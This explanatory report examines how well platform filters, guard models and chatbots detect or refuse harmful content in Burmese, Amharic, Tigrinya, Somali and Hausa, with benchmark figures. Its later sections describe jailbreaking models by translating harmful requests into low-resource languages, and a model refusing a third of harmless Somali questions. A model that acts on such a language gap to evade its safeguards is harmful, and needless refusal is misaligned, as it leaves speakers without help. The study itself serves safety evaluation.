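proactive detection rate = found first by Facebook / (found first by Facebook + reported first by users)

Facebook's proactive detection rate is the share of the hate speech it acted on that it found itself, rather than through user reports, so the rate leaves out hate speech that nobody found. In the third quarter of 2018, Facebook acted on about 64,000 items, of which it had found about 40,000 itself and users had reported 24,000, a rate of 63%. The rate would be the same whether Facebook had missed another 10,000 items, and so dealt with 86% of the hate speech on the site, or had missed 3 million and dealt with 2%.

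The rate can also rise because users report fewer posts. If users had given up on the reporting system and sent in only 10,000 valid reports instead of 24,000, the rate would have risen to 80% without Facebook finding any more posts.

The lower of the two invented shares is plausible. Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022) cites an internal Facebook estimate from July 2019 that the company acted on about 2% of the hate speech on its platform. Yet in the same quarter Facebook published a worldwide proactive detection rate for hate speech of about 80%. The 2% estimate was also for the whole platform, and the share in Myanmar may have been higher or lower.

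Facebook would have had to take a random sample of Burmese posts, have native speakers label them and count the hate speech still online to learn how much it had missed. BSR asked the company to include this kind of estimate in published figures for Myanmar. In 2026 Facebook still published its regular enforcement figures only for the world as a whole.

### Moderation and amplification

Critics accused Facebook of two failures in Myanmar. They said that its poor moderation left up posts that broke its rules, and that its software for ranking and recommending posts amplified the hatred. The three best-known investigations put different weight on these failures.

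The United Nations fact-finding mission on Myanmar, in its 2018 report, called the role of social media significant and Facebook's response "slow and ineffective", although improved in the months before the report. The mission did not decide how far Facebook posts had led to violence. It wrote that this question needed an independent investigation, and regretted that Facebook could not provide data for the country. Its chairman, Marzuki Darusman, had made a stronger claim in March 2018, months before the final report, when he said that social media played a "determining role", according to Time magazine. That phrase is often attributed to the mission itself.

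BSR interviewed about 60 people in and around Myanmar, as well as Facebook staff. Facebook paid for the work, but BSR kept control of the text. Most interviewees thought Facebook's rules were sound but poorly enforced. BSR concluded that Facebook was "directly linked" to hate speech and incitement through its users but did not cause or contribute to them. This distinction affects whether a company owes victims a remedy. BSR also warned against overestimating Facebook's role, because the state and the army bore the main responsibility.

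BSR recommended research into how hate speech spread but did none itself, and it did not audit Facebook's systems. Its finding that Facebook did not contribute is therefore little evidence about whether those systems amplified hate speech. Opinio Juris' *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018), a commentary on an international law blog, argued that BSR had avoided the hard questions the UN mission had raised.

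Amnesty's central argument was that Facebook's ranking and recommendation software amplified inflammatory posts because they kept people on the site. It said the company, by then called Meta, had "substantially contributed" to the harm done to the Rohingya. On this view, better moderation could never have been enough. Much of the evidence came from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked in 2021. In one, from 2016, company researchers wrote that the recommendation systems made extremism worse.

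In one of Amnesty's examples, Facebook released a set of stickers for a Myanmar campaign against hate speech, and users put them on hateful posts as a rebuke. An activist who had promoted the campaign said the software counted each sticker as a sign of interest and showed the posts to more people.

Amnesty has good evidence that the software could amplify hatred and that the company knew it, but much less evidence of how large the effect was in Myanmar in 2017, because the most revealing documents describe the platform as a whole. A deliberate campaign was also under way. UN investigators concluded in 2024 that the military had run a secret network of pages to spread fear and hatred of the Rohingya, according to The Star's *Myanmar army behind Facebook pages spewing hate speech* (2024). Those pages might have reached a very large audience even with a neutral ranking system, and only Meta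 has the data to separate the effect of the ranking system from that of the campaign.

Facebook admitted that it had moderated poorly. Su wrote that it had been "too slow". Warofka, giving BSR's conclusion in Facebook's words, wrote that before 2018 the company had not done enough to prevent people from using the site to incite violence. In August 2018 Facebook banned 20 people and organisations, including Min Aung Hlaing, the head of the army, who seized power in a coup in 2021.

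Meta has said far less about amplification. When Amnesty asked what the company had done before 2017 to stop its software from promoting hatred of the Rohingya, Meta replied that its investments since then had been significant and that it could not discuss the earlier period because of lawsuits. Rohingya refugees had sued the company for $150 billion in 2021.

### Two tests from outside

In March 2022 the campaign group Global Witness tested how Facebook screened advertisements in Burmese. It submitted eight advertisements containing real hate speech against the Rohingya. Facebook approved them all, and the group withdrew them before anyone could see them. The sample was small, but bad luck is an unlikely explanation. If the screening had caught one in three such advertisements, all eight would have been approved only about 4% of the time. Advertisements should be easier to police than ordinary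 posts, since Facebook checks them before they appear.

The only recent test of ordinary posts is Human Rights Myanmar's *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* (2026). Between August 2025 and July 2026, the group searched Facebook, Telegram and TikTok for public posts serious enough that international law allows or requires restricting them. It found 612, 232 of them on Facebook. More than half of the Facebook posts targeted the Rohingya.

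The group watched each Facebook post for a month without intervening, then reported those still online. It used ordinary accounts inside Myanmar with no visible link to the organisation, and appealed whenever Facebook rejected a report.

| Stage | Posts still up | Share of the 232 |
|---|---|---|
| When found | 232 | 100% |
| After one month | 100 | 43% |
| After reports | 97 | 42% |
| After appeals | 84 | 36% |

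Within a month, 57% of the posts disappeared. Facebook accepted 3 of the 100 reports that followed, rejected 89 and never answered 8. It accepted 15% of the appeals.

Facebook turned down most of the reports exactly 96 or 120 hours after the group sent them, and most of the appeals after exactly 156 hours. The reports and appeals it accepted showed no such pattern. Human Rights Myanmar suggests that some reports may have reached a deadline and closed automatically before a person or program judged them, but says that batch processing or some other routine could also explain the intervals.

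The sample came from keyword searches, Facebook's own recommendations and tips from other organisations, so the percentages do not describe hate speech in Myanmar as a whole. The 57% is not a detection rate, because the group could not tell whether Facebook's software had caught a missing post, another user had reported it, or its author had deleted it. The figure may also understate how much Facebook removes, because posts that the software deleted within minutes were gone before anyone could find them.

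The low success rate of the reports also needs careful interpretation. For the study, the group reported only posts that were still online after a month, and these may have been the harder cases. Three quarters of the original 232 posts contained mockery or slurs about identity, while only about 1% called for imminent violence. The group reported the most dangerous posts immediately and left them out of the study. Meta had also loosened its rules on hateful speech in January 2025, so it may have rejected some reports because it now permits such posts, not because it couldn't read Burmese. Human Rights Myanmar believes that posts this serious would generally still break the rules.

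That change of policy greatly reduced removals worldwide. Zuckerberg announced that automatic systems would concentrate on illegal content and severe violations. Removals for hateful conduct then fell from 12.2 million in the second half of 2024 to 2.5 million in the second half of 2025, and removals for violence and incitement fell from 11.5 million to 1.4 million. The study cannot show that the change caused what it found in Myanmar.

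Moderation seems to have improved since 2018. In August 2018, Reuters and researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, counted more than 1,000 hateful posts, comments and images on Facebook, some of them up to six years old. That sample is not comparable with the later one, but it is hard to imagine 57% of it disappearing within a month.

### From platforms to language models

The lessons apply most directly to guard models, which do much the same job as Facebook's classifiers and will also misclassify text in an encoding they weren't trained on. Zawgyi text from old Burmese web pages can also end up in a language model's training data unless someone converts it to Unicode. Like Facebook, a developer that counts only the Burmese requests its guard model blocked will know little about the harmful ones it missed.

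Facebook also acquired millions of Burmese users before it had people who could read what they wrote. A chatbot developer can easily do the same.

The main difference is that a platform spreads what its users write, while a language model writes the text itself. The people who incited violence on Facebook were fluent in Burmese, even though the company understood little of it. A propagandist who relies on a model is limited by how well the model writes Burmese, but this protection shrinks as models improve. The developer can also use safety training to try to stop the model from writing harmful text, whereas Facebook had no such control over what its users wrote.

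An ordinary chatbot has no close counterpart to Facebook's amplification. Its answer goes to one person, who has to post it somewhere before it can stir up a crowd, and then the platform's filters matter again. But a model could increase the volume of harmful posts. The military needed people to write for its secret pages, and a model with weak safeguards in Burmese could do much of that writing.

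User reports are even less useful with a chatbot than they were on Facebook. The Rohingya and the groups that support them could see the public posts and complain about them. Conversations with a chatbot are private, and someone who has just obtained incitement from one has no reason to report it.

Language models, however, are much easier to test. To find out what Facebook missed, outsiders had to search for real hate speech or submit their own and withdraw it before it appeared. A researcher can send harmful requests directly to a model and publish the results without exposing anyone to the text.

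## How well do automatic filters detect harm in Amharic, Tigrinya and other conflict-zone languages?

Facebook's filters did badly in Ethiopia as well as in Myanmar, and its own staff estimated that they did even worse in Afghanistan. Two competing text encodings may have contributed to the failures in Burmese, but Amharic and Tigrinya have no such problem. Facebook had also had two years to learn from its mistakes in Myanmar when war broke out in Tigray, in northern Ethiopia, in November 2020.

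### Ethiopia during the Tigray war

Nearly a year before the war, David Kaye, then the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of expression, urged social media companies to set up channels for Ethiopian groups to report dangerous posts quickly, according to the opinion article *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (Gathimba, 2026). Reuters reported in October 2021, from documents leaked by Frances Haugen, that in 2020 Facebook still had no classifier for hate speech in Amharic or Oromo, Ethiopia's two largest languages. A Facebook spokeswoman replied that the company had since acquired detection technology for both languages and hired more people who knew the country.

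The following month, Meta said it had acted on more than 92,000 pieces of hate speech in Ethiopia between May and October 2021, and had found about 98% of them before any user complained. The 98% figure is again a proactive detection rate, which leaves out hate speech that nobody found.

Global Witness tested the new filters in June 2022 as it had tested the Burmese ones. It submitted 12 advertisements in Amharic containing real hate speech from Facebook. The hate speech targeted Amhara, Oromo and Tigrayan people, and some of it called for people to be killed. Facebook approved all 12. The company said that the advertisements should not have passed and that it had invested heavily in Ethiopia, including in Amharic. Global Witness then submitted two more, and Facebook approved those too. If the screening had caught one in five such advertisements, it would have approved 14 in a row only about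 4% of the time.

Posts stayed up partly because software was missing, but according to Gathimba, Facebook also preferred "soft actions", which stop short of removal, because it did not want to lower a measure of user engagement. If so, many hateful posts would have stayed online even with a perfect classifier. Facebook also had "trusted partners" in Ethiopia, local groups that could report dangerous posts to it directly. Some complained that staff were complacent about their reports, and one recalled that employees had refused to be "arbiters of truth".

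Amnesty International concluded in October 2023 that Meta had contributed to abuses against Tigrayans through poor moderation and software that amplified hatred. Meta rejected the conclusions. Amnesty is not a neutral observer here, because one of the people now suing Meta over Ethiopia worked for Amnesty.

### The Kenyan lawsuit

On 3 November 2021, a group of men followed Meareg Amare, a Tigrayan chemistry professor at Bahir Dar University, to his home and shot him dead. In the preceding weeks, Facebook posts had identified him as Tigrayan and accused him of links to the Tigray People's Liberation Front, the party fighting the Ethiopian government. His son, Abrham Meareg, had reported two posts that gave his father's location, and Facebook removed neither before the killing, according to an allAfrica article by people involved in related litigation.

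Abrham Meareg, Fisseha Tekle and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan legal organisation, sued Meta in Kenya in December 2022. Facebook posts had falsely called Fisseha, an Amnesty legal adviser, an agent of the Front. The plaintiffs allege that Facebook's algorithms amplified hateful content during the war, and they want a restitution fund for victims. allAfrica's *Kenya* puts the fund at $2.4 billion.

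Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no power over it because it was not registered in Kenya, and that Facebook's terms of service required such disputes to be heard in a US court. In April 2025 Justice Lawrence Mugambi ruled that the case could go ahead because content moderators had worked on the posts in Kenya (Capital FM, 2025). He sent the case to the Chief Justice, who appoints panels for major constitutional questions, and Meta asked for permission to appeal, according to Amnesty International's *Kenya* (2025).

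The next hearing, on 12 November 2026, was about whether the claimants could add new evidence, which Meta opposed. Almost four years after they filed the case, no court had ruled on whether Facebook's systems contributed to the killing. By then the truce that ended the war in November 2022 had collapsed.

The claim concerns amplification more than detection. Because the son reported the posts himself, it is at least as much evidence about Facebook's human reviewers as about its filters, though the filters had weeks to find the posts.

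### Afghanistan

In an internal study, Facebook employees estimated that the company acted on 0.23% of the hate speech in Afghanistan, a rate they called "worryingly low". Kissane's *Meta in Myanmar, Part III* collects this and similar estimates from Haugen's documents. Worldwide, employees estimated that Facebook deleted 3 to 5% of hate speech and about 0.6% of violence and incitement.

Nobody outside Meta can check how it drew its samples. As Kissane points out, the public excerpts are also one-sided, because Haugen disclosed the documents that contradicted Meta's public statements. But several teams reached similarly low figures.

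In October 2021 Guy Rosen, a Facebook vice president, responded to press reports about such estimates. He argued that the right measure was how much hate speech people saw, not how much Facebook removed. Hate speech made up about 5 of every 10,000 views, he said, and that rate had fallen by almost half over the previous three quarters. His argument is reasonable, since Facebook can also show a hateful post to fewer people without deleting it. But the figure was global, so the rate in Dari or Pashto could have been far higher without noticeably changing it.

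A leaked memo explains how a company with many engineers could miss 95% of hate speech. Its author wrote that the usual method was to pay people to label 100,000 posts, train a classifier on them, and let it delete posts automatically wherever it was right 95% of the time. The author thought this would never "make much of a dent".

### Why a rare harm causes so many false alarms

The memo's 95% is a requirement for precision, the share of flagged posts that really are harmful. Recall is the share of all harmful posts that the filter flags. A filter's operator can raise either one at the expense of the other by moving the threshold. Researchers often combine the two in a single number, the F1 score:

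precision = harmful posts flagged / all posts flagged

recall = harmful posts flagged / all harmful posts

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 runs from 0 to 1, or from 0 to 100 in most papers on this subject, and is low if either precision or recall is low.

Of the three numbers, only recall does not depend heavily on how common the harm is. A hypothetical filter might flag 90% of calls to violence and, by mistake, 2% of harmless posts. In a test set that is half harmful, about 98% of the posts it flags would be harmful. In real traffic, where perhaps one post in 1,000 calls for violence, it would flag about 22 harmless posts for every harmful one.

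| Setting | Harmful posts | Harmless posts | Harmful posts flagged | Harmless posts flagged | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced test set | 1,000 | 1,000 | 900 | 20 | 98% | 90% | 94 |
| Real traffic | 100 | 99,900 | 90 | 1,998 | 4% | 90% | 8 |
| Real traffic, stricter threshold | 100 | 99,900 | 20 | 1 | 95% | 20% | 33 |

With the looser threshold, someone has to read about 2,100 posts to find 90 calls to violence. That is two days' work at the pace Facebook's former reviewers described, which is feasible if the company has reviewers who read the language. Without such reviewers, the company has to let the software delete posts by itself, which requires the stricter threshold and leaves 80 of the 100 calls to violence online.

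Deleting everything above the looser threshold would be worse in a different way, because many of the 1,998 harmless posts would be news about the parts of Ethiopia at war. In December 2021 Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions, cited expert briefings saying that Ethiopian media barely covered these areas and that people relied on Facebook for news about them.

(Accuracy, the share of all posts that a filter labels correctly, is useless here. A filter that never flagged anything would be 99.9% accurate.)

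### Hate speech in five languages

*AfriHate* (Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues, 2025) compares two kinds of filter on a collection of tweets in 15 African languages, including five spoken in conflict zones. Three or four native speakers labeled each tweet as hateful (attacking people for belonging to a group), abusive (insulting someone) or neutral.

The first was AfroXLMR-76L, a small language model whose original training covered all 15 languages. The researchers fine-tuned it (trained it further) on the labelled tweets. The other was GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of 2024, which is much larger but got only instructions and 20 labelled examples in its prompt. The table gives the macro F1 (the plain average of the F1 scores for the three labels) and the F1 for hate alone. Kappa measures how much the labellers agreed, from 0 for no more than chance to 1 for complete agreement.

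| Language | Tweets labelled as hate | Kappa | Macro F1, fine-tuned small model | Macro F1, GPT-4o | Hate F1, fine-tuned small model | Hate F1, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 2,246 | 0.63 | 76 | 66 | 78 | 68 |
| Tigrinya | 2,940 | 0.46 | 74 | 56 | 85 | 64 |
| Oromo | 2,293 | 0.63 | 70 | 65 | 80 | 73 |
| Somali | 388 | 0.46 | 61 | 63 | 33 | 45 |
| Hausa | 343 | 0.75 | 78 | 59 | 73 | 41 |

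The small model outperformed GPT-4o clearly in Amharic, Tigrinya and Hausa and narrowly in Oromo. Training on a few thousand labelled tweets therefore helped more than GPT-4o's much larger general training. Open models did much worse when given only the instructions. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had a macro F1 of 27 in Tigrinya, no better than guessing.

Somali is the exception, probably because the small model had too little hate speech to learn from. The model did well in Hausa with even less, most likely because Hausa labellers agreed much more often than Somali ones, which made the examples consistent. Agreement in Tigrinya was as low as in Somali, but the model had over seven times as many hateful examples to learn from.

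The Tigrinya scores for hate look better than they are because about 58% of the Tigrinya tweets in the collection are hateful, a result of the researchers using keywords to find them. A filter that labelled every tweet as hate would have a precision of 58%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of about 73 on that label. GPT-4o scored lower than that, at 64, and the small model scored moderately higher, at 85. On neutral Tigrinya tweets, the small model scored only 63. In real traffic, where nearly all posts are harmless, such a filter would raise many false alarms.

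Muhammad and colleagues write that nobody should use models trained on their data to remove content automatically, and that a native or near-native speaker should check each decision. Few platforms have enough Tigrinya speakers at that level to do this. The small model's scores come from a single training run, so differences of two or three points mean little.

The best evidence on Burmese filters still comes from field tests rather than laboratory tests. Global Witness's 2022 test, in which eight advertisements were approved, and Human Rights Myanmar's more recent tracking of posts don't provide precision or recall, so nobody can compare Burmese filters with the Amharic ones. A laboratory test would also have to include text in the Zawgyi encoding, or it would overestimate how well a filter handles text from old phones.

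### Coded insults and words that change meaning

Before building the Hausa collection, Muhammad and colleagues searched Twitter for known insults and found that most of the tweets were harmless, partly because the same word can be friendly in one region and hostile in another. *Aboki* means "friend" in northern Nigeria, where most Hausa speakers live, but in the south it can be an insult for northerners. A filter that processes only the text has no information about where the author lives. To collect enough hateful tweets, they had native speakers pick out likely examples first, but an automatic filter works without that help.

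The war in Tigray from 2020 to 2022 gave some political words new meanings. *Weyane* was the name of a Tigrayan uprising in the 1940s, and the Tigray People's Liberation Front later used it proudly for itself. During the war, opponents used it as an insult, sometimes for any Tigrayan. Government officials called the Front's leaders "the junta", and people came to use that word for ordinary Tigrayans too. Both words also appeared in thousands of news reports. A classifier trained in 2019 would have treated them as ordinary political vocabulary, while one trained only on wartime tweets might flag historical writing that uses them.

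The tweets in AfriHate end in 2023, so a filter trained on them won't cover the vocabulary people have begun using since the truce in Tigray collapsed. Updating the filter will require new labels from the same few native speakers who are living through the fighting or have relatives there.

Some of the most dangerous posts contain no insult. Facebook users called Meareg Amare a snake, which a filter could perhaps learn to catch. Others complained that the posts about him were warning him and urged people to hurry. Readers can recognize the threat in those comments only if they know what the other comments said and what has happened to people like him, so a filter that checks one comment at a time will usually let them through.

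Content policies can also leave out kinds of hate that matter in a conflict. AfriHate's labellers marked 2,251 of the hateful Tigrinya tweets as political and 573 as ethnic. Meta's rules on hateful conduct protect ethnicity and religion but not political affiliation. Where a party and a people share a name, an attack on the party may be an attack on the people, and a filter that applies the rules closely will let it through.

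A large general model may be able to make up for missing labels in a dialect. AfriHate has only 716 training tweets in Algerian Arabic. At detecting hate in that dialect, the small model scored 27 after training on Algerian tweets alone and 56 after training on all the languages, while GPT-4o scored 71. GPT-4o's training data presumably includes a great deal of Arabic in many dialects. That data may also help with Sudanese Arabic, which AfriHate does not cover, but it would not help with Beja or Masalit.

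### Guard models

Guard models, the filters around a chatbot, are usually language models themselves. Many can process a whole conversation and return a category of harm or a written explanation along with the verdict. Static guards apply a fixed list of harms learned in training, while dynamic guards take a written policy as input with each check, so an aid organisation can write its own rules without retraining anything.

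*AFRIGUARD* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test of automatic filters in the languages of conflict zones. It covers Amharic, Oromo, Hausa and seven other African languages, with about 1,000 test requests in each. A language model wrote scenarios set in particular countries, and native speakers checked that they were plausible. Each scenario was the basis for two harmful and two harmless requests on the same subject. For a scenario about fake refugee charities in Goma, in eastern Congo, one of the harmless requests is about how to register a charity. A filter therefore can't score well just by flagging every mention of refugees.

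Nearly half of the guards had an F1 of 53 or lower in the African languages. Since half of the requests are harmful, tossing a coin would give about 50. Size did not help much, and the 9-billion-parameter version of Google's ShieldGemma did better than the 27-billion-parameter one. Meta's Llama Guard models and WildGuard erred mostly by missing harmful requests, whereas the other guards erred mostly by flagging harmless ones. An operator who switched from one guard to another might therefore miss fewer threats but block more harmless requests, such as those from nurses, without seeing much change in the F1.

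General-purpose models detected harm better than the specialised guards. The commercial ones made far fewer errors of both kinds, although DeepSeek's V4 Flash was about 15 points worse in the African languages than in English. The best open model, with an F1 of 91, was a version of Alibaba's Qwen that other researchers had trained further on African languages. Naming the type of harm was much harder. No model reached 60 on that task, and the specialised guards averaged 33 at most.

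A general-purpose model may refuse to work as a filter. Azime and colleagues used three models to judge other models' answers and counted how often the judgment failed or the provider blocked it. For harmful requests in African languages, this happened with 71% of judgments by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 36% by Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, compared with 63% and 5% in English. It almost never happened with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. An operator who counted each block as a warning would get false alarms, because 11% of Claude's judgments on harmless requests in African languages were also blocked, compared with 3% in English.

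### Translating first

In AFRIGUARD, most of the guards and other models scored higher on the English version of the requests than on the African-language versions, and those best at spotting harm often had the largest gap. The gap gives a rough idea of how much an operator can gain by translating messages into English before the guard reads them.

Those results are an upper limit on how well the filters would work in practice, though. The team wrote the requests in English and then translated them into Amharic or Hausa, so the English version contains no translation errors. In real use, someone in a hurry writes the text in Amharic, and a program translates it into English, which can introduce errors.

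Translating messages into English before filtering them adds errors that differ from the guard's own. Suppose that a guard catches 50% of harmful messages in Amharic and 90% in English, and that translation preserves the threat in 85% of messages. If the guard catches nothing in the rest, translating first raises recall from 50% to about 77% (0.85 × 0.9). But the 15% lost in translation will mostly be the coded threats and slurs that matter most in a conflict, such as *aboki*, which will always be translated as "friend".

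Translation also creates false alarms. A word-for-word translation of a proverb can make a harmless remark about slaughtering a goat for a feast look like a threat. But translation also cleans up spelling mistakes and mixed scripts that would cause errors if the guard ran on the original. Running the guard on both the original and the translation would catch more harm, but it would also flag harmless text that looks dangerous in either version.

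### Local rules in local languages

Some harms depend on the country, and a guard can catch them only if its policy covers them. *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tested how well guards follow such policies in ten African languages, including Hausa and Swahili but not Amharic, Tigrinya or Somali.

The test cases are based on provocative questions that 155 doctors, teachers, lawyers, religious leaders and other experts in six African countries wrote for a Google project. For each question, OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote a policy of five to eight rules suited to the country and the subject. Two other models then wrote pairs of short conversations, one in which the chatbot follows the policy and one in which it breaks a rule. The team translated everything into the African languages with Google Translate and discarded translations that scored badly on an automatic quality measure.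 That left 2,307 test cases, 278 of them in Hausa.

The guard has to detect whether the chatbot broke the policy. Abdullahi and colleagues tested 15 models in three settings: everything in English, the conversation in an African language with the policy in English, and both in the African language. The table gives F1 scores for nine of the models.

| Model | Type | All in English | African conversation, English policy | All in the African language |
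|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeMoGuard 8B | Static guard | 37 | 2 | 1 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Static guard | 50 | 45 | 38 |
| PolyGuard 7B | Static multilingual guard | 58 | 61 | 61 |
| CultureGuard 8B | Static multilingual guard | 87 | 70 | 67 |
| DynaGuard 8B | Dynamic guard | 82 | 68 | 75 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | Dynamic guard | 97 | 85 | 78 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | Dynamic guard | 95 | 81 | 52 |
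| Llama 3.3 70B | General model | 99 | 88 | 77 |
| DeepSeek 3.1 671B | General model | 98 | 83 | 81 |

About half of the conversations break a rule, so a guard that flagged every conversation would score about 67. PolyGuard, Llama Guard and NeMoGuard all scored below this in the African languages. The comparison is somewhat unfair to static guards because they apply their own list of harms, while the test uses rules they never learned. This also explains their low scores in English. But CultureGuard and the dynamic guards, which did well in English, lost 7 to 43 points when everything was in an African language.

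Most of the better models handled conversations in African languages best when the policy stayed in English. The large version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard had the biggest drop, from 81 to 52, when the policy was translated too. Poor translation may explain part of this. In Hausa, the policies had an average quality score of 66 out of 100 before the team discarded the worst, compared with 93 for the conversations, presumably because rules full of conditions are harder to translate than chat. Whatever the cause, a guard will probably follow its rules better if operators keep them in English, even for users who write in Hausa.

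Error rates differed a great deal between languages. With English policies, the models misjudged 19% of conversations in Swahili, which has the most text of the ten languages, and 41% in Ewe, a language of Ghana and Togo.

Real conversations would probably be harder for filters to classify than these test conversations. Both the policies and the conversations were machine-generated, starting from English, and then machine-translated. Only four native speakers checked the translations, with 20 examples each, and they set the quality threshold for all ten languages.

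### When only the language of the policy changes

In a small test for Mozilla.ai, *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, Pakzad and Nissani isolated the effect of the policy's language. They wrote 30 questions that asylum seekers or the officials who interview them might ask a chatbot, each in both English and Farsi, the Iranian form of the language Afghans call Dari. Three chatbots answered all 60 questions. Three guards then scored every answer twice, once against a policy in English and once against the same policy in Farsi.

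Since the answer and the meaning of the policy stayed the same, the scores should not have changed. The researchers counted a shift of two points or more on a five-point scale as a discrepancy. The guard Glider had discrepancies in 36 to 53% of cases, depending on which chatbot wrote the answer, while FlowJudge had them in 0 to 3.3% (at most 2 of 60). The third guard, which used OpenAI's small model GPT-5-nano, gave only a pass or a fail, and its verdict flipped in 10 to 21% of cases.

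A two-point shift in Glider's score can turn an acceptable answer into a clear violation. If an organisation translated its policy for its Afghan staff, its chatbot might begin to block different answers even though the rules had not changed. Glider also sometimes flagged names and terms that were not in the answer, and in one case it treated the user as Syrian without any basis. These fabrications were more common when the policy or the conversation was in Farsi.

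FlowJudge's steady scores are not enough reason to choose it. A guard that gave every answer five out of five would have a discrepancy rate of zero, but it would never catch anything. FlowJudge's average scores were close to that, between 4.2 and 5.0, so there was little room for a drop of two points. Pakzad, who speaks Farsi and has worked on refugee issues, scored the same answers lower, between 3.6 and 4.5 on average.

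The scores for one chatbot, Mistral Small, suggest that FlowJudge was missing real problems. Pakzad rated the chatbot's Farsi answers about half a point lower than its English ones (3.55 against 4.10), while FlowJudge, using the English policy, rated them about half a point higher (4.65 against 4.20).

The evidence is still thin because Pakzad was the only human judge and the researchers ran Glider and FlowJudge only once each. With single runs, some of Glider's shifts may be random variation that would appear even if the policy stayed in the same language. Glider was also stricter than the human judge, scoring most of the chatbots about a point or more lower on average, but strictness alone doesn't make a guard more trustworthy. To tell a steady guard from a lenient one, researchers need to test it on answers known to break the policy, such as those in UbuntuGuard, and count how many it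 lets through in each language.

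## How often do language models refuse harmful requests in Somali, Hausa, Amharic and Burmese?

Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, machine-translated 520 harmful English requests into twelve languages and sent them to OpenAI's GPT-4. Their best-known figure is that GPT-4 gave harmful help on 79% of the requests in at least one of Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani. The highest rate for a single language was 53%, in Zulu, compared with 1% in English. GPT-4 refused 96% of the same requests in Ukrainian and 94% in standard Arabic, so its failures were linked to a shortage of data in the language rather than to war. That version of GPT-4 was superseded long ago, and the study tested none of the low-resource languages of conflict zones, including Somali, Hausa, Amharic and Burmese.

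### Somali

Dahir published the most detailed results for any of these languages in May 2026, after testing four models on the 100 paired requests of SomaliBench. The models were Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, Google's Gemma 2 9B, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B and Cohere's Aya 23 8B, all small open models from 2024 that run on a good laptop. Each received every request once in English and once in Somali, after a short English instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest.

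A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, sorted the 800 answers into refusals, harmful answers and unclear output. An answer that gave any substantive help counted as harmful, even with a warning. The judge declined to label 34 answers, which Dahir labelled by hand.

| Model | Refused, English | Refused, Somali | Refusal gap in points (95% interval) | Harmful, English | Harmful, Somali | Unclear, Somali |
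|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 7% | 93 (88 to 98) | 0% | 12% | 81% |
| Aya 23 8B | 83% | 5% | 78 (68 to 87) | 17% | 4% | 91% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 96% | 25% | 71 (61 to 80) | 4% | 4% | 71% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100% | 60% | 40 (31 to 50) | 0% | 10% | 30% |

The gaps are far too large to be due to chance, and they appeared in all seven categories of harm. But most of the missing refusals were replaced by answers in the wrong language, repeated fragments of Somali, or text on another subject, rather than by harmful help.

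Qwen is the clearest case. Of its 100 Somali answers, 25 were refusals, 4 were harmful and 71 were unclear, which gives three very different rates:

refusal rate = 25 / 100 = 25%

refusal rate among intelligible answers = 25 / (25 + 4) = 86%

unsafe rate = 4 / 100 = 4%

In English, Qwen refused 96% of requests and gave harmful answers to 4%. Its unsafe rate was the same in both languages, even though its refusal rates differed by 71 points. Among intelligible answers, the refusal gap shrinks to 10 points. This smaller gap is uncertain because only 29 answers were intelligible, so the true refusal rate among such answers could be anywhere from about 70% to 95%. The 29 may also be unrepresentative, for example if they came from the requests with the most words that Qwen could recognise.

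Labelling every answer either safe or unsafe would give a misleading picture of Qwen in Somali, however the 71 unclear answers were counted. Qwen would be 96% safe, the same as in English, if they counted as safe, but 75% unsafe if they didn't.

Like Qwen, Gemma refused 86% of the time when its answer was intelligible (60 of 70), but Llama refused in only 7 of 19 such cases. Aya gave intelligible answers to just 9 requests, too few to draw conclusions about how often it refuses. It was also the only model that gave more harmful answers in English than in Somali.

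Dahir then read the 30 Somali answers that counted as harmful. Only nine were coherent passages mainly in Somali. All nine came from Gemma, which had the best Somali, even though it also had the highest refusal rate. The others were short assertions, broken or repetitive Somali, or technical text mixed with computer code. Some of these could still be useful to an attacker, since code does not depend on good Somali grammar. The study did not rate how dangerous each answer was.

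### What happened with harmless Somali questions

To find out whether the models could use Somali at all, Dahir later gave them 50 harmless requests and labelled the answers by hand.

| Model | On topic | Helpful | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 62% | 32% | 4% |
| Aya 23 8B | 22% | 2% | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6% | 2% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0% | 0% | 12% |

Qwen gave no on-topic answers in Somali. Its unclear answers to harmful requests probably had little to do with safety training, because it could not answer other questions either. The same is true of Llama.

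In Somali, Aya refused 34% of the harmless requests but only 5% of the harmful ones. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since the judge model labelled most of the responses to harmful requests and may have applied a different definition of refusal. But there is no sign that Aya's refusals in Somali depended on whether a request was harmful. A Somali speaker who asked it everyday questions would be refused about a third of the time and get a helpful answer about one time in fifty. Cohere does not list Somali among the 23 languages that Aya 23 supports, though people can still use the model in Somali.

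Gemma, by contrast, refused 60% of harmful requests in Somali and 4% of harmless ones, so much of its safety training carries over to the language. The harmless requests were needed to rule out a general tendency to refuse requests in Somali.

Several features of the test may have widened the gaps. Three of the four models were compressed, which may damage their Somali more than their English. The English requests were already public, so developers may have used them in safety training, while the Somali versions were new. One person translated the requests, checked the judge and labelled the harmless set. The judge and Dahir agreed on all 74 answers in a sample, but mostly because the answers were easy to tell apart. These weaknesses make the exact size of the gaps uncertain, but they are unlikely to explain a fall from 100% to 7%.

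### Hausa and its neighbours

For Hausa, two studies from 2026 reported refusal rates as far apart as about 40% and 100%, partly because they counted refusals differently.

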